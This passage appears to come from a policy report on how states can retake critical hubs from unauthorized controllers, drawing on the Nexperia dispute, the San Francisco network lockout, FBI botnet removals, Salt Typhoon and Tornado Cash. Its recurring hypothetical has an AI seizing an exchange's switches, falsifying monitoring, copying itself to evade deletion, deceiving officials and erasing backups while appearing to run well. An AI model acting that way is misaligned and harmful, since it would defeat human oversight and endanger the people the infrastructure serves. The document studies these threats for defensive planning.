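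The dispute has hurt both sides financially. Nexperia recorded $1.18 billion in one-off losses after losing control of five Chinese subsidiaries, although its 2025 revenue held steady at $2.04 billion, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia books $1.18bn in one-off losses after losing control of Chinese units* (2026). Wingtech's revenue fell 93 percent in the first nine months of 2026. Nexperia's interim chief executive thinks the company could still reunite with its Chinese operations, according to TechNode's *Nexperia interim CEO says chipmaker could still reunite with China operations* (2026).

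### Hubs split across jurisdictions

Who counts as an unauthorized controller of Nexperia depends on whose law applies. Under the Dutch rulings, the managers in Dongguan are defying their lawful superiors, while Wingtech regards the court-appointed officials in Nijmegen as having taken control illegitimately. Each group controls operations where its own country's courts and police can protect it.

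The Dutch measures probably protected the European factories, which were within reach of European courts, but they could not protect the flow of chips, which also required cooperation from the Chinese plants. China had a similar problem because Dongguan needed wafers from Europe. Farrell and Newman argue that leverage over a hub depends on jurisdiction, and these cases show that this applies separately to each part of a divided hub.

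That leverage fades as each side replaces what it has lost. In August 2026 the Chinese unit said it had rebuilt a domestic supply of large wafers after 330 days, according to DIGITIMES's *Nexperia China rebuilds 12-inch local supply chain after 330 days* (2026). Headquarters is adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. If a government unintentionally splits a company, the two parts may be operating as separate companies a year later.

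### Closing a bank over a weekend

Bank regulators take over companies much faster, and they do it routinely. Their procedure, called resolution, closes a failing bank while keeping its essential services available.

On Thursday, March 9, 2023, customers tried to withdraw $42 billion from Silicon Valley Bank in California. The state's regulator closed the bank the next morning and made the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) its receiver. On Monday the FDIC began running a temporary "bridge" bank that held all the deposits, and customers could use their money again. First Citizens Bank bought most of the business two weeks later.

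The FDIC needed no emergency legislation because existing law gave it the powers of the bank's shareholders, directors and officers as soon as it became receiver, and allowed it to create the bridge bank. It had specialists who had closed hundreds of banks after the 2008 financial crisis. The bank's records listed who was owed what, and the FDIC gave employees a reason to stay by offering them temporary jobs at higher pay.

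Officials still improvised some of the response that weekend. Most of the deposits exceeded the insurance limit, and officials decided only on Sunday to protect them in full. The bank's British subsidiary caused far less trouble than Nexperia's Chinese one. It was a separate company with its own accounts, and the Bank of England sold it to HSBC for one pound by Monday morning. British and American regulators were cooperating, unlike the Dutch and Chinese governments.

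A bank is also an unusually easy business to move. Deposits and loans are legal claims, so an order can transfer them to a new company overnight, unlike a refinery or a room full of switches. If an AI had controlled Silicon Valley Bank's account software, the FDIC would have owned the records but could not have trusted them.

### Prepared and improvised takeovers

A takeover is prepared if the law, people, records and a plan are in place before the trigger, and improvised if officials have to find them afterwards. Most recent cases fall between the two. Rosneft's trustee had a new law and some experience, while the British government had to write its law but inherited a willing workforce. The Dutch minister had a law that nobody had used for over 70 years and no evident plan for a Chinese refusal.

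Planning for an operator's failure is most common in finance. Large banks in the United States and Europe must help prepare plans for their own failure, and EU law requires similar plans for clearing houses, which stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. Britain has special administration regimes for energy networks, water companies, air traffic control and some payment systems. Few if any countries have an equivalent for internet exchanges or commercial data centers.

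Extending these regimes to such hubs would help, but the regimes would need changes because most are meant for insolvent companies. A solvent exchange with an AI in its switches would not qualify, and an administrator trained as an accountant would not know how to deal with the AI.

### A trustee at the example hub

Appointing a trustee to run the example hub would do no more against the AI than taking possession would. It would help more if two rival boards were each giving the engineers orders, because a trustee could give the staff one lawful boss while a court decided which board was right, much as the Enterprise Chamber did in Europe. A trustee could also reassure nervous suppliers, as the Bundesnetzagentur tries to do for Rosneft's companies, and the state could guarantee payment for new switches.

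If the exchange's switching software were managed from an office abroad, the trustee would have to rely on the staff there to follow instructions. A government could identify such dependencies beforehand by asking the company which functions it could run if its foreign offices were cut off.

A prepared takeover would start with a law that named the responsible department and made loss of operational control a trigger. The department would keep a current list of the hub's tenants and cables, and spare switches running clean software, both stored outside the building. It would also have agreements with engineers at other exchanges, who would practice the takeover about once a year. With these preparations, officials might move the exchange's members to clean equipment within a day or two, instead of spending the first day finding out whom to call.

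## Legal control and control of the machines

Nexperia's headquarters had Dutch court rulings in its favor but could not make the managers of its Chinese plants obey. A government can also lose control of equipment it owns. In July 2008, San Francisco suspended the engineer who ran its computer network, and police arrested him three days later. The city still could not administer the network until he gave up the passwords.

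### The San Francisco lockout

Terry Childs was the city's principal network engineer. According to the California Court of Appeal's *People v. Childs* (2013), he set up a fiber-optic network that came to serve more than 65 city departments. From the spring of 2007, only he had the administrative access needed to diagnose faults or change how the network worked. His manager knew this was dangerous but did not confront him, fearing that he would work less. In February 2008 Childs refused a direct instruction to hand over the passwords. By March he had also arranged that, if the power went off, the main equipment would lose the settings it needed to work.

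| Date in 2008 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 9 | The city reassigns Childs, who gives his managers false passwords. A police inspector warns him that refusing to cooperate may be a crime. He leaves with a backup of the configurations in his backpack. |
| July 9–11 | Staff find devices that could let someone reach the network from outside. They disconnect the devices and install new monitoring. |
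| July 12 | Police arrest Childs. |
| July 17 | Technicians see that gentle methods will not get them in soon, and start to risk interrupting service. |
| July 19 | The city puts off electrical work planned for this day at its data center, because a power cut might erase the configurations. |
| July 21 | Through his lawyer, Childs gives the mayor the passwords and the backup. The first attempt to log in fails, and he has to supply more information. |

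The network ran throughout without an outage, and Childs argued at trial that he had therefore denied no one service. The jury convicted him anyway, and the appeals court upheld the conviction because for 12 days the city could not repair its network, add departments to it or remove him as its administrator. He received a four-year sentence and had to repay the city almost $1.5 million.

San Francisco could also have erased the equipment and rebuilt the configurations. An expert estimated that this would cost $300,000, less than half of the $646,000 that the city paid outside consultants. But rebuilding might have disrupted the network for days. The city had ample authority and could reach every machine, but it held back mainly because it needed the network to keep working.

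The arrest may well have helped, because Childs was in jail on $5 million bail when he gave up the passwords. He said he gave them to the mayor because he wanted proof that he had handed them over.

### The parts of operational control

The San Francisco case is useful because the city had some parts of operational control from the first day and lacked others.

| Part | What it consists of | Who had it on July 9, 2008 |
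|---|---|---|
| Credentials | The passwords and keys that the equipment accepts | Childs |
| Software | Programs and settings that the holder can inspect, change and restore | Childs |
| Skilled staff | People who know how to run the equipment | The city, with help from the manufacturer, Cisco |
| Physical access | The ability to reach, unplug or replace the equipment | The city |
| Trustworthy monitoring | Readings and logs that an unauthorized controller can't falsify or avoid | Nobody at first, though the city had some by July 11 |

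An emergency order can bring in officials and engineers, but it can't produce a password that only one person knows or a clean copy of software that nobody kept. Physical access can make up for missing credentials, because whoever has a machine can usually reset it, as Childs's manager had counted on doing. But unless somebody has saved the configurations, a reset leaves the owner with an empty machine.

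Even after changing every password, an operator needs monitoring to tell whether somebody else still has access. Monitoring is easy to overlook because it doesn't make a machine do anything.

### Removing intruders with a warrant

American law lets the government remove intruders from other people's computers without first asking the owners. The FBI does this with a search warrant under Rule 41(b)(6)(B) of the Federal Rules of Criminal Procedure. A single magistrate judge can authorize agents to search computers remotely and to copy or seize data on them, even outside the judge's district. The agents must be investigating the crime of damaging computers without authorization, and the damaged computers must be in five or more federal court districts. An FBI affidavit published by the Justice Department explains that the rule's drafters had in mind botnets, which are networks of hijacked devices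 that an intruder controls together.

Here, agents "seize" a computer by deleting the intruder's program or cutting its connections, not by taking the computer away. According to the affidavit, a hijacked device is a tool of crime, and courts have long let the government seize such tools from innocent owners.

In 2021, agents used the rule on email servers running Microsoft Exchange, where hackers had left "web shells," small programs for controlling a server remotely. The warrant let the agents copy and delete the listed web shells, but not take other content or otherwise change how the servers worked, according to the Justice Department's *Motion to Partially Unseal Search Warrant and Related Documents* (2021). The FBI asked to carry out the warrant at any hour over 14 days. It also asked to wait up to 30 days before telling the owners, so that the hackers would not find out and change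 their programs.

| Operation | Earliest known activity | Removal | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Exchange servers | January 2021 | April 2021 | The original flaws and any other malware |
| Router botnet | February 2022 | December 2023, announced January 31, 2024 | Routers too old for security updates, and any other malware |
| PlugX, a program for controlling and stealing from computers | 2014 | August 2024 to January 3, 2025 | Computers that hackers could infect again |

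In the Exchange case, Microsoft disclosed the break-ins on March 2, 2021. Many owners cleaned their own servers, but a scan on March 31 found that others had not. The FBI sought a warrant for access starting about April 9, and on April 13 the Justice Department (2021) announced that agents had removed one hacking group's remaining web shells from hundreds of computers. Only about nine of the 42 days between the two announcements fell between the scan and the start of the warrant. Officials spent most of the time waiting for owners to act, which was sensible because an owner can also repair the flaw. The FBI did not repair it or look for anything else the hackers had installed, so any other program already planted through a web shell would have remained.

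The router operation took longer. A Chinese state-sponsored group called Volt Typhoon was using hundreds of home and small-office routers to hide where its attacks on American infrastructure came from. The United States and its allies warned about the group on May 24, 2023, more than six months before the FBI removed its malware from the routers. The FBI also blocked the routers from rejoining the botnet, but restarting a router removed the block, according to the Justice Department's *U.S. government disrupts botnet People’s Republic of China used to conceal hacking*. The FBI urged owners to replace the routers, which it could not do for them with a warrant for data.

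The PlugX malware had been in use for at least ten years before the FBI began deleting it. French police and the French security company Sekoia.io led the international operation. Sekoia.io had found that outsiders could send the malware an instruction to delete itself. The FBI tested the instruction and then needed nine warrants, over about five months, to remove PlugX from roughly 4,258 American computers and networks, according to the Justice Department. The operation covered only the version that one Chinese group used, and owners still had to update their software to avoid another infection.

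In all three operations, the FBI had to be able to send commands to or through the intruder's software. A more careful intruder might not leave that opening, and some intruders fight back. When the FBI disrupted another Chinese botnet of more than 200,000 devices in September 2024, the hackers tried and failed to stop the operation, according to the Justice Department's *Court-Authorized Operation Disrupts Worldwide Botnet Used by People’s Republic of China*.

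The hackers also rebuild their networks. *China's Private-Sector Botnets Are Worth Disrupting* (Uren, 2026) reports that a sister network of the router botnet has more than doubled in size since the FBI's operation. Volt Typhoon itself built a new network and used it to infiltrate hundreds of critical infrastructure networks, according to *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon’s covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026). *China’s ‘Volt Typhoon’ quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the hacking operation lasted three years and also affected Energy Department facilities. Uren still thinks the disruptions are worthwhile, and he is probably right, since the hackers lose time and equipment. But clearing a set of devices achieves much less than stopping whoever controlled them.

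The government has kept using the method. In April 2026 the Justice Department announced that the FBI had reset routers hijacked by Russian military intelligence in more than 23 states. In August it seized the internet domains of two Chinese hacking platforms, which made both inoperable, according to MeriTalk.

Japan passed an "active cyber defense" law in 2025 to shorten this kind of delay. It lets the police, and the military in the gravest cases, enter and disable computers that attackers are using. An independent commission normally has to approve this in advance, but officials can notify it afterwards if there is no time. The law also gives the government access to some communications data to detect attacks, and requires infrastructure companies to report intrusions. If the Exchange case is typical, those two provisions might save more time than the power to disable computers, because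 the warrant accounted for little of the delay there. The law would not give officials a hub's passwords or clean copies of its software.

### Salt Typhoon

Salt Typhoon, a suspected Chinese hacking group, broke into at least nine large American telephone and broadband companies, including Verizon and AT&T. It collected phone records and targeted the phones of senior politicians, including Donald Trump, then a presidential candidate. The companies had strong reasons to want the hackers out, and the government wanted to help. If legal authority and a willing operator were enough to remove an unauthorized controller, getting the hackers out should have been fairly easy.

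In late 2024, American officials said it was "impossible" to predict when they would fully evict the Salt Typhoon hackers, according to Briefly's *Senator demands Mandiant hand over telco Salt Typhoon probes*. A few weeks later, in December, AT&T and Verizon said their networks were secure. The companies have since said that assessments by Mandiant, a security firm they hired, support this, but they refuse to release them, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Seeks Digital Forensics Expert’s Assessments of AT&T and Verizon Network Security*.

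Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, asked Mandiant for the documents by August 6, 2025, but did not get them. In February 2026, fourteen months after AT&T and Verizon had called their networks secure, she asked for a hearing with their chief executives. The committee's *Cantwell Demands AT&T, Verizon CEOs Come Clean on Salt Typhoon Hacks* includes her letter, which cites reports that the hackers are probably still inside American networks. It also quotes a former head of the Federal Communications Commission's public safety bureau, who doubted that the companies would do enough "without a strong verification regime." The commission adopted security rules after the hack, but its Republican majority rescinded them in November 2025.

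Cantwell had opposed that decision, so she has a political interest in showing that the networks are unsafe, and the reports she cites don't prove that they are. The companies also have a decent reason to keep the assessments secret, since the documents presumably list weaknesses that other hackers could use. But they could show them to senators in private. Until they do, outsiders can't check the companies' claim that the hackers are gone.

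Such a claim is hard to check even with full access. In September 2025, American and allied agencies warned that Chinese state hackers were altering the large routers at the core of telephone companies' networks to keep long-term access. Engineers who rely partly on those routers' own records to find the hackers can't be sure that the records are complete.

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that there is a 50 percent chance that intruders remain in a network, and that a search would find them 70 percent of the time if they were there. If the search finds nothing, the chance that they remain falls to about 23 percent (0.15 ÷ 0.65). If the intruders have tampered with the equipment so that the search would find them just 10 percent of the time, the chance falls only to about 47 percent (0.45 ÷ 0.95). In both cases, the company could honestly report that it had searched and found nothing.

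T-Mobile seems to have done better. SC Media's *T-Mobile cybersecurity staff cut cable to expel Chinese hackers* (2026) reports that, after months of looking for suspicious activity in 2024, the company's security chief and three colleagues went to a data center in Bellevue, Washington, and cut the cable of a compromised system. They could be sure that the cable no longer carried data without trusting any software. But they needed those months of monitoring to find the right cable, and they had caught the hackers early. T-Mobile says it kept the hackers away from customers' calls and texts, but TeleSemana's *T-Mobile revela cómo contuvo a Salt Typhoon* (2026) points out that the company's account has too little technical detail for anyone else to confirm this.

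The government has also had trouble removing companies that it had the legal power to exclude. Federal authorities had cracked down on three Chinese state-owned carriers, but in August 2026 a House investigation found that the carriers still had equipment, data center space and network connections in the United States. *Chinese telecoms kept footholds in US despite crackdowns, probe finds* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that one of their networks appeared in routes to Salt Typhoon's servers. *Chinese carriers never left US networks, House report says* (Constantin, 2026) says the bipartisan report links these footholds to Salt Typhoon's hack. Internet traffic crosses many companies' networks, so an appearance in a route is weak evidence that a carrier helped the hackers. The leftover equipment is a clearer failure, because finding it mostly required someone to check for it.

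Officials had also been warned. A June 2022 report commissioned by CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, described "major structural vulnerabilities" in American telephone networks. CISA kept the report from the public for four years, according to *US Was Warned of Telecoms Risk Years Before Salt Typhoon Hack* (Gallagher, 2026). Senator Ron Wyden says Congress could have prevented the hacks by imposing security standards if CISA had published the report at once. That is uncertain, because two former officials told Gallagher that the hackers did not get in through one of the main weaknesses it described, an old signaling system that telephone networks use. Mandatory standards might still have helped, especially if they had required outside inspections.

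### Regaining control of the example hub

At the example hub, the company has skilled staff and physical access, while the AI controls the credentials, software and monitoring. The company is in a worse position than San Francisco was, because Childs did not control what the city's engineers saw on their screens.

The FBI's warrant rule would be little help at first because it requires damaged computers in at least five districts, and the hub is in one place. The company could invite the FBI in. For computers belonging to tenants who refused or couldn't be found, agents could ask a local judge for an ordinary warrant. They would also need evidence of a crime. Stolen credentials would probably be enough, but if an engineer gave the AI its permissions by mistake, there may have been no crime.

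The rule would be useful if the AI had copied itself to computers across the country, because one judge could then authorize agents to delete all the copies they could reach. But the agents would need a way to make the copies delete themselves, and an AI that wanted to survive would be unlikely to provide one.

At the hub itself, the company should recover monitoring first. Engineers could use handheld test equipment to see which cables were carrying data, and the electricity company could supply its own meter readings. Next, the engineers could install clean software on new or erased switches, away from the old network, and create new credentials there. If they changed the passwords through the existing system, they would be typing the new ones into software that the AI controls.

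They would need a trustworthy copy of the switches' configurations, kept outside the building. San Francisco put off electrical work because it had no such copy. If the company at the example hub had none, cutting the power to stop the AI might also erase the settings the exchange needed to restart. After the lockout, San Francisco gave several engineers administrative access and put a backup on a server they could all reach. The hub's backup should be offline, since the AI could alter any copy it could reach.

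Engineers from another exchange could then check the work, preferably with their own instruments. They could not prove that the AI was gone, but officials could limit the damage from a mistake by letting member networks reconnect a few at a time. San Francisco's technicians were still working on the network in late November 2008, four months after they got the passwords. If many businesses needed the exchange back within days, replacing every switch would probably be quicker than working out which ones were safe, but the exchange would be closed in the meantime unless its staff could run part of it by hand.

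## Operators with no person to command

A government trying to stop a piece of software may find nobody who controls it, whereas San Francisco's officials knew who had the passwords to their network. The developers may have given up their access, or the software may run on machines whose owners don't know about it. Premise 3, that an order reaches someone able and willing to carry it out, would then be false.

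### What emergency law needs people for

Each part of an emergency power, from the order to the payment for property, assumes there is a person or company to deal with.

| Part of the law | Software that a company runs | Software that nobody can change |
|---|---|---|
| An order to a named recipient | The company can switch the software off | No recipient can switch it off |
| Punishment for willful refusal | Executives have a reason to obey | People who can't comply are not willfully refusing |
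| Control of property | Officials can take the servers | The code may not legally be property |
| Payment to the owner | The owner has less reason to resist | There is no owner to pay |

Punishment and payment work by influencing someone's decisions. An AI might respond to a threat or an offer, but it has no liberty or money of its own for a court to take. Powers over property remain more effective, because officials can remove a server whether or not the AI running on it complies. Removing a server helps only if the software depends on that particular machine.

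### A program that nobody can alter

Tornado Cash, a service for hiding where cryptocurrency came from, is the best-documented case of a government trying to stop software that nobody could switch off. It runs mainly on Ethereum, a blockchain, or public record of transactions that thousands of independent computers maintain together. People can upload programs called smart contracts to Ethereum, and these run whenever a user sends the right instruction and pays a fee. Whoever writes a smart contract can keep the ability to change it or permanently give that ability up.

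*The Impact of Sanctions on decentralised Privacy Tools* (Cristodaro, Kraner and Tessone, 2025) describes how the service works. A user who wants to hide the source of 100 ether, Ethereum's currency, generates a secret number and deposits the money with a scrambled version of that number. The program stores the scrambled version with everyone else's. Later, the user submits a mathematical proof that they know the secret behind one of the stored entries, without revealing which one. The program checks the proof and pays 100 ether into a new account.

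All the deposits in one pool are the same size, so an observer can't match a withdrawal to a deposit by its amount. The service also needs many depositors to hide whose money is being withdrawn. If a pool has only one depositor, anyone can tell, but if it has 1,000, an observer who knows nothing else has a one in 1,000 chance of guessing correctly.

*Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024) recounts that the developers of Tornado Cash uploaded its first programs in 2019. In 2020 they gave up control over the pools in a public procedure with more than 1,100 participants. Since then, at least 20 of the programs have been impossible for anyone to change or delete. An organization of people who hold a token called TORN can vote on some optional features, but not on the pools.

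This design protects users as well as criminals. *Regulating Decentralized Systems*, a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper by Brownworth, Durfee and colleagues (2024), reports that an attacker gained full control of the voting system in May 2023. Even so, the attacker could not have rewritten the pools, because the voters had no power to do so.

### The sanctions and what happened to use

The United States Code's *International Emergency Economic Powers* is the basis of most modern American sanctions. It lets the President prohibit dealings in any property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, after declaring a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary threat" that comes at least substantially from abroad. Willful violations are punishable by up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. People who comply in good faith are protected from lawsuits.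 The act does not require the government to compensate owners of frozen property.

Sanctions suit an unreachable target because they bind the people who might transact with it. The target doesn't have to receive an order or obey it.

On August 8, 2022, the Treasury Department put Tornado Cash on its sanctions list. It listed the website, 37 smart contracts and a donation address, and said that criminals had used the service to launder more than $7 billion since 2019. A Dutch court later put the figure at about $2.2 billion. Users included the Lazarus Group, a North Korean hacking organization, but also a man who wanted to donate to Ukraine without Russian hackers tracing him.

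The pools kept running, but far fewer people used them. Early estimates of the decline come from *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* (2022) and from the analytics firm Chainalysis, whose findings Blockworks reported in *OFAC Sanctions’ Impact on Crypto Crime a Mixed Bag, Chainalysis Finds*. The data company Bitquery later examined seven years of Ethereum records.

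| Source | What it measured | Decline |
|---|---|---|
| *On How Zero-Knowledge Proof Blockchain Mixers Improve, and Worsen User Privacy* | Daily deposits, up to October 1, 2022 | About 83 percent |
| Blockworks, citing Chainalysis | Money coming in during the first 30 days | 68 percent |
| Brownworth and colleagues | Average weekly transactions on Ethereum, up to December 2023 | About 72 percent |
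| Cristodaro and colleagues | Weekly transactions on three blockchains, within a month | More than 90 percent |
| Bitquery | Deposits into 19 Ethereum pools, within two months | About 90 percent |

The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods and use different baselines, but all show a large, fast drop. On the day of the announcement, 230 users withdrew 48,900 ether. The drop was never complete, however, and over the next eight weeks 487 accounts deposited ether worth about $63 million.

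Use of Tornado Cash fell because people who ran services around its pools cooperated. The main websites went offline, so users had to deal with the programs directly, and some cryptocurrency exchanges blocked the listed addresses. Ethermine, which had processed more Tornado Cash transactions than any other Ethereum miner, stopped processing them.

Brownworth and colleagues also studied the "builders" who have since taken over much of the choosing of transactions for each new Ethereum block. Twelve builders produced about 79 percent of the blocks in the sample. Some large builders started leaving out Tornado Cash transactions after a court upheld the sanctions in August 2023. Two builders then produced more than half of the blocks that still included such transactions.

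So a service with no operator came to depend heavily on two businesses, even though the network has thousands of computers. The transactions still went through, and earlier research had found delays of only seconds. Blocks containing them paid lower fees than others, so Brownworth and colleagues conclude that the remaining builders acted on principle. But some may not have bothered to filter, or may have been foreigners with no duty to comply.

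Researchers disagree about how much money stayed in the pools. Brownworth and colleagues found that by the end of 2023 balances had recovered in all but the largest pools, which took 100-ether deposits. Cristodaro and colleagues say the value of the Ethereum pools fell by over two-thirds within 18 months, from more than 200,000 ether, and kept falling. But their own counts of deposits and withdrawals up to June 2025 imply that about 148,000 ether remained, so the claim of a recovery looks more reliable.

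### *Van Loon* and the meaning of property

Six users sued the Treasury Department and lost in the district court. A federal appeals court reversed that decision on November 26, 2024, more than two years after the sanctions began. Judge Willett, writing for the court, reasoned that the act lets the President block property, and that property means something a person can own. Nobody can keep others from using the pools, as an owner normally could.

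The Treasury Department cited its regulations, which count contracts and services as property. Willett answered that a contract needs two parties, and that the pools have no operator who could agree to one. He also thought that a service involves human effort, whereas the pools are a tool.

The district court had compared the Tornado Cash pools to a vending machine, which also makes an offer to anyone who walks up. Willett replied that a vending machine has an owner who can unplug it. Tornado Cash's developers could not shut the pools down, even if they wanted to keep North Korea out. For the same reason, the sanctions had not physically stopped the North Korean hackers from withdrawing their money.

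The ruling did not cover programs that somebody can still change, and it left open whether Tornado Cash is an "entity" that the government may sanction. The government can still punish people for dealing with the Lazarus Group, which was on the sanctions list before Tornado Cash was. Willett acknowledged that leaving uncontrollable technology outside the act has real downsides, but said only Congress could fix that.

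The Treasury Department did not appeal, according to Venable's *A Legal Whirlwind Settles* (2025). In its *Notice* (2025), the department told the district court that it had taken Tornado Cash off the sanctions list on March 21. It kept one developer, Roman Semenov, on the list, according to DeFi Education Fund's *Treasury Department Officially Delists Sanctions on Tornado Cash* (2025). The department argued that the delisting ended the case, but the users still wanted a judgment, according to Paul Hastings' *A Whirlwind of Change*. They presumably wanted to prevent the department from listing the pools again.

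It is less clear how far use recovered. Cristodaro and colleagues found little or no rebound, but their data end three months after the delisting. Bitquery says deposits returned quickly. TRM Labs' *The TOP Takeover* (2026) estimates that Tornado Cash's share of cryptocurrency mixing peaked near 59 percent before the sanctions, fell to about 16 percent, and passed 40 percent by late 2025. This is weaker evidence of a recovery than it seems, because a share can also rise when competitors shrink.

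Criminals still use Tornado Cash. On July 23, 2026, its busiest day of the year up to then, users made 968 deposits worth about $57 million, according to The Defiant's *Tornado Cash Logs 968 Deposits in Busiest Day of 2026, L2Beat Says* (2026). One thief deposited $44 million of that in under two hours.

### Prosecuting the developers

Prosecutors could not control the Tornado Cash pools, but they could charge the people who had made them. In May 2024, a Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev, one of the developers, to five years and four months in prison for money laundering. Pertsev argued that the technology made it impossible for him to prevent abuse. The court answered that he should have built in a way to act against abuse, according to Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024).

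In August 2025, an American jury convicted another founder, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business. According to Willkie's *Tornado Cash cofounder convicted* (2025), the jurors could not agree on the two more serious charges, conspiracy to launder money and conspiracy to violate the International Emergency Economic Powers Act. The founders paid for critical infrastructure and cashed out more than $12 million in profits, according to *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York. This may be consistent with Willett's finding that the pools paid the founders nothing, since fees and tokens also existed outside the pools.

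Pertsev's lawyer, Judith de Boer, objects that police do not raid a carmaker because a robber escaped in one of its cars. She points out that the contracts stayed in use while Pertsev was in prison, and asks whether someone should be responsible forever for code they can't change. DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?* (2026) reports her remarks and says that no date has been set for his appeal.

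De Boer's comparison works better for a programmer who published code and left than for founders who kept developing the service and knew that thieves were using it. But she is right about the contracts. A prison sentence can't restore control that a developer has already given up, though it can discourage other developers from doing the same.

The two rulings also create opposite incentives for developers. Giving up control of the code puts it beyond the reach of sanctions under *Van Loon*, but under the Dutch ruling it is no defense and may help to convict the developer.

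### Whether orders fail without an addressee

Tornado Cash suggests a general argument about automated operators:

1. An emergency order works only if it reaches somebody who can do what it requires.
2. Some automated operators have nobody who can stop them.
3. Therefore, emergency orders fail against those operators.

The obvious reply is that premise 2 is almost never true. Nearly all software has an owner, a host, an electricity supplier, or users. Even the Tornado Cash pools run on physical computers. Brownworth and colleagues put the number of computers maintaining Ethereum at about 7,500, and note that a change to Ethereum itself could alter the pools. If enough of the people running those computers agreed, they could stop Tornado Cash.

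In practice, no government can order all of them to do so, because they are in many countries. Shutting down Ethereum would also stop every other service on it. Premise 2 is therefore more defensible as the claim that some operators have nobody within a government's reach who can stop them without unacceptable disruption.

Another weakness in the argument is that an order can succeed without stopping the software. The sanctions never stopped the pools, but they probably made money laundering harder, because they drove away many of the users thieves needed for cover. Use fell by 70 to 90 percent, much of it within weeks, which was a considerable success if the aim was to reduce laundering.

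This success may not carry over to a hub. A mixer becomes less useful as its customers leave, but software that has taken over a power station's controls doesn't depend on willing customers. Driving users away from a captured exchange would reduce the controller's leverage but wouldn't return the machines to the company.

### A scale of automated operators

An order's effect depends mostly on how many people can still stop the software and whether they are within the government's reach.

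| Kind of operator | Example | Who can still stop it | What an order can achieve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-run software | The Frankfurt exchange's route server | The company, its staff and its electricity supplier | A full stop, if they have operational control |
| Software on rented machines | The hacking agent in the Brown University scenario | The customer, the hosting company and its suppliers | A full stop at that site, even if the customer refuses |
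| Software copied across countries | A downloadable AI model | Whoever runs each copy | A stop to the copies within reach |
| Unalterable code on a public blockchain | Tornado Cash's pools | Only the network's participants acting together | Less use, through pressure on users and intermediaries |

How hard a service is to stop has little to do with how sophisticated its software is. The Tornado Cash pools follow a few fixed rules and can't adapt, but they are hard to stop because they run on a public blockchain and their developers gave up control of them.

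Many services that call themselves decentralized belong higher in the table than they seem to. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* says that many organizations behind such networks keep some control, so the reasoning of *Van Loon* would probably not protect them. Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink* describes legislation that requires some organizations to use smart contracts that people can amend. Complying could expose their code to sanctions again. Lawmakers can therefore require in advance that someone be able to carry out the state's orders, though this works only for developers who obey the law.

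Most commercial AI systems are run by a company or on rented machines. The June 2026 restrictions on Anthropic's newest models took effect worldwide because one company controlled access to the models. A company with that control can still act slowly, as OpenAI did after the Hugging Face break-in.

Downloadable models are harder to stop because an order to the developer can prevent new official downloads but can't recall the copies people already have. Most copies do nothing unless somebody runs them, so a government could still order those people to stop, but it may not know who they are. Closing one site at a time won't stop an AI that can move to another.

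An AI is unlikely to run entirely as unalterable code, because Ethereum limits how much computation fits in each block and a large model needs far more. Its need for powerful computers is a weakness, because somebody has to own them and pay for their electricity. But unlike the pools, an AI could respond to an order, for example by deceiving the person who received it.

### Addressees at the example hub

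At the example hub, officials would have many people to call. Premise 3 therefore holds for an order to unplug the cables, but not for an order to stop the traffic by typing commands.

Finding someone to order would be harder if the AI were running somewhere else. If it used rented machines in the same country, investigators would first have to identify them, but the hosting company could then switch them off without understanding what was on them. If the host was abroad and refused, the President might use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act to threaten its American assets and business. The host would have good reason to comply if it needed dollars, but otherwise it might ignore the threat.

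The act would do little at the exchange itself. It applies only to threats that come substantially from abroad, so an engineer's mistake at an American company would not qualify. It also doesn't let the President restrict personal communications that transfer nothing of value, which would rule out a general order to stop the exchange's traffic.

The company could prepare by listing, for each automated system, where it runs, who can stop it and how they would do so by hand. A regulator could bar a hub from relying on any system whose entry nobody could complete. A physical stop switch that needed two people in the building would be harder for an intruder to misuse than a password, but the company would have to keep two people on duty there at night.

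## Whether the state can do without the hub

Officials may have the power to close a hub, and people able to do it, and still decide against it because closing it would do more harm than leaving it in the wrong hands. San Francisco made a mild version of this choice when it held back from forcing its way into its locked network. Premise 5, that the state can bear losing what the hub does, therefore depends partly on how much harm the loss would cause.

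Whether a state can do without the hub also depends on manual fallback, the ability to run a facility by hand when its control software is off or untrusted. A state can more easily cope with switching off a hub's software if people can keep some of the service going without it.

### Comparing the losses

Suppose officials are sure that an unauthorized controller has the hub. They can close it now and reopen it with clean equipment, or leave it running until they have a replacement ready elsewhere. Closing is the cheaper choice if

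*c* × *R* < *h* × *T*

where *c* is the loss per hour of closure, *R* is the number of hours needed to restore service, *h* is the expected loss per hour of hostile control, and *T* is the number of hours that hostile control would otherwise last.

In a hypothetical case, closing the hub costs $2 million an hour and leaving it under hostile control costs $0.5 million an hour. Restoring service takes 72 hours, and a replacement would be ready in 240. Officials should wait in this case, but a change in either hourly cost or in the restoration time can reverse that conclusion.

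| Case | Loss from closing | Loss from waiting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | $144 million | $120 million | Wait |
| Closure costs $1 million an hour | $72 million | $120 million | Close |
| Hostile control costs $1 million an hour | $144 million | $240 million | Close |
| Restoring service takes 48 hours | $96 million | $120 million | Close |

The loss from hostile control is the hardest to estimate because most of it may come from an unlikely disaster. The $0.5 million hourly loss could consist of $0.1 million in theft and poor service, plus $0.4 million from a 0.01 percent chance each hour of a $4 billion disaster. Nobody could tell during an emergency whether that chance was 0.01 or 0.02 percent, but at 0.02 percent the hourly loss would be $0.9 million and officials should close the hub.

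Officials can also underestimate the cost of waiting. In the original example, another day of hostile control costs $12 million, while closing the hub costs $144 million, so officials who think only about the next day will never close it. If the replacement is repeatedly delayed, waiting will have cost as much after 12 days as closing the hub at the start would have.

A clever controller could take advantage of this by running the hub well, which would keep the visible losses low, while erasing the saved settings that engineers would need to restore service.

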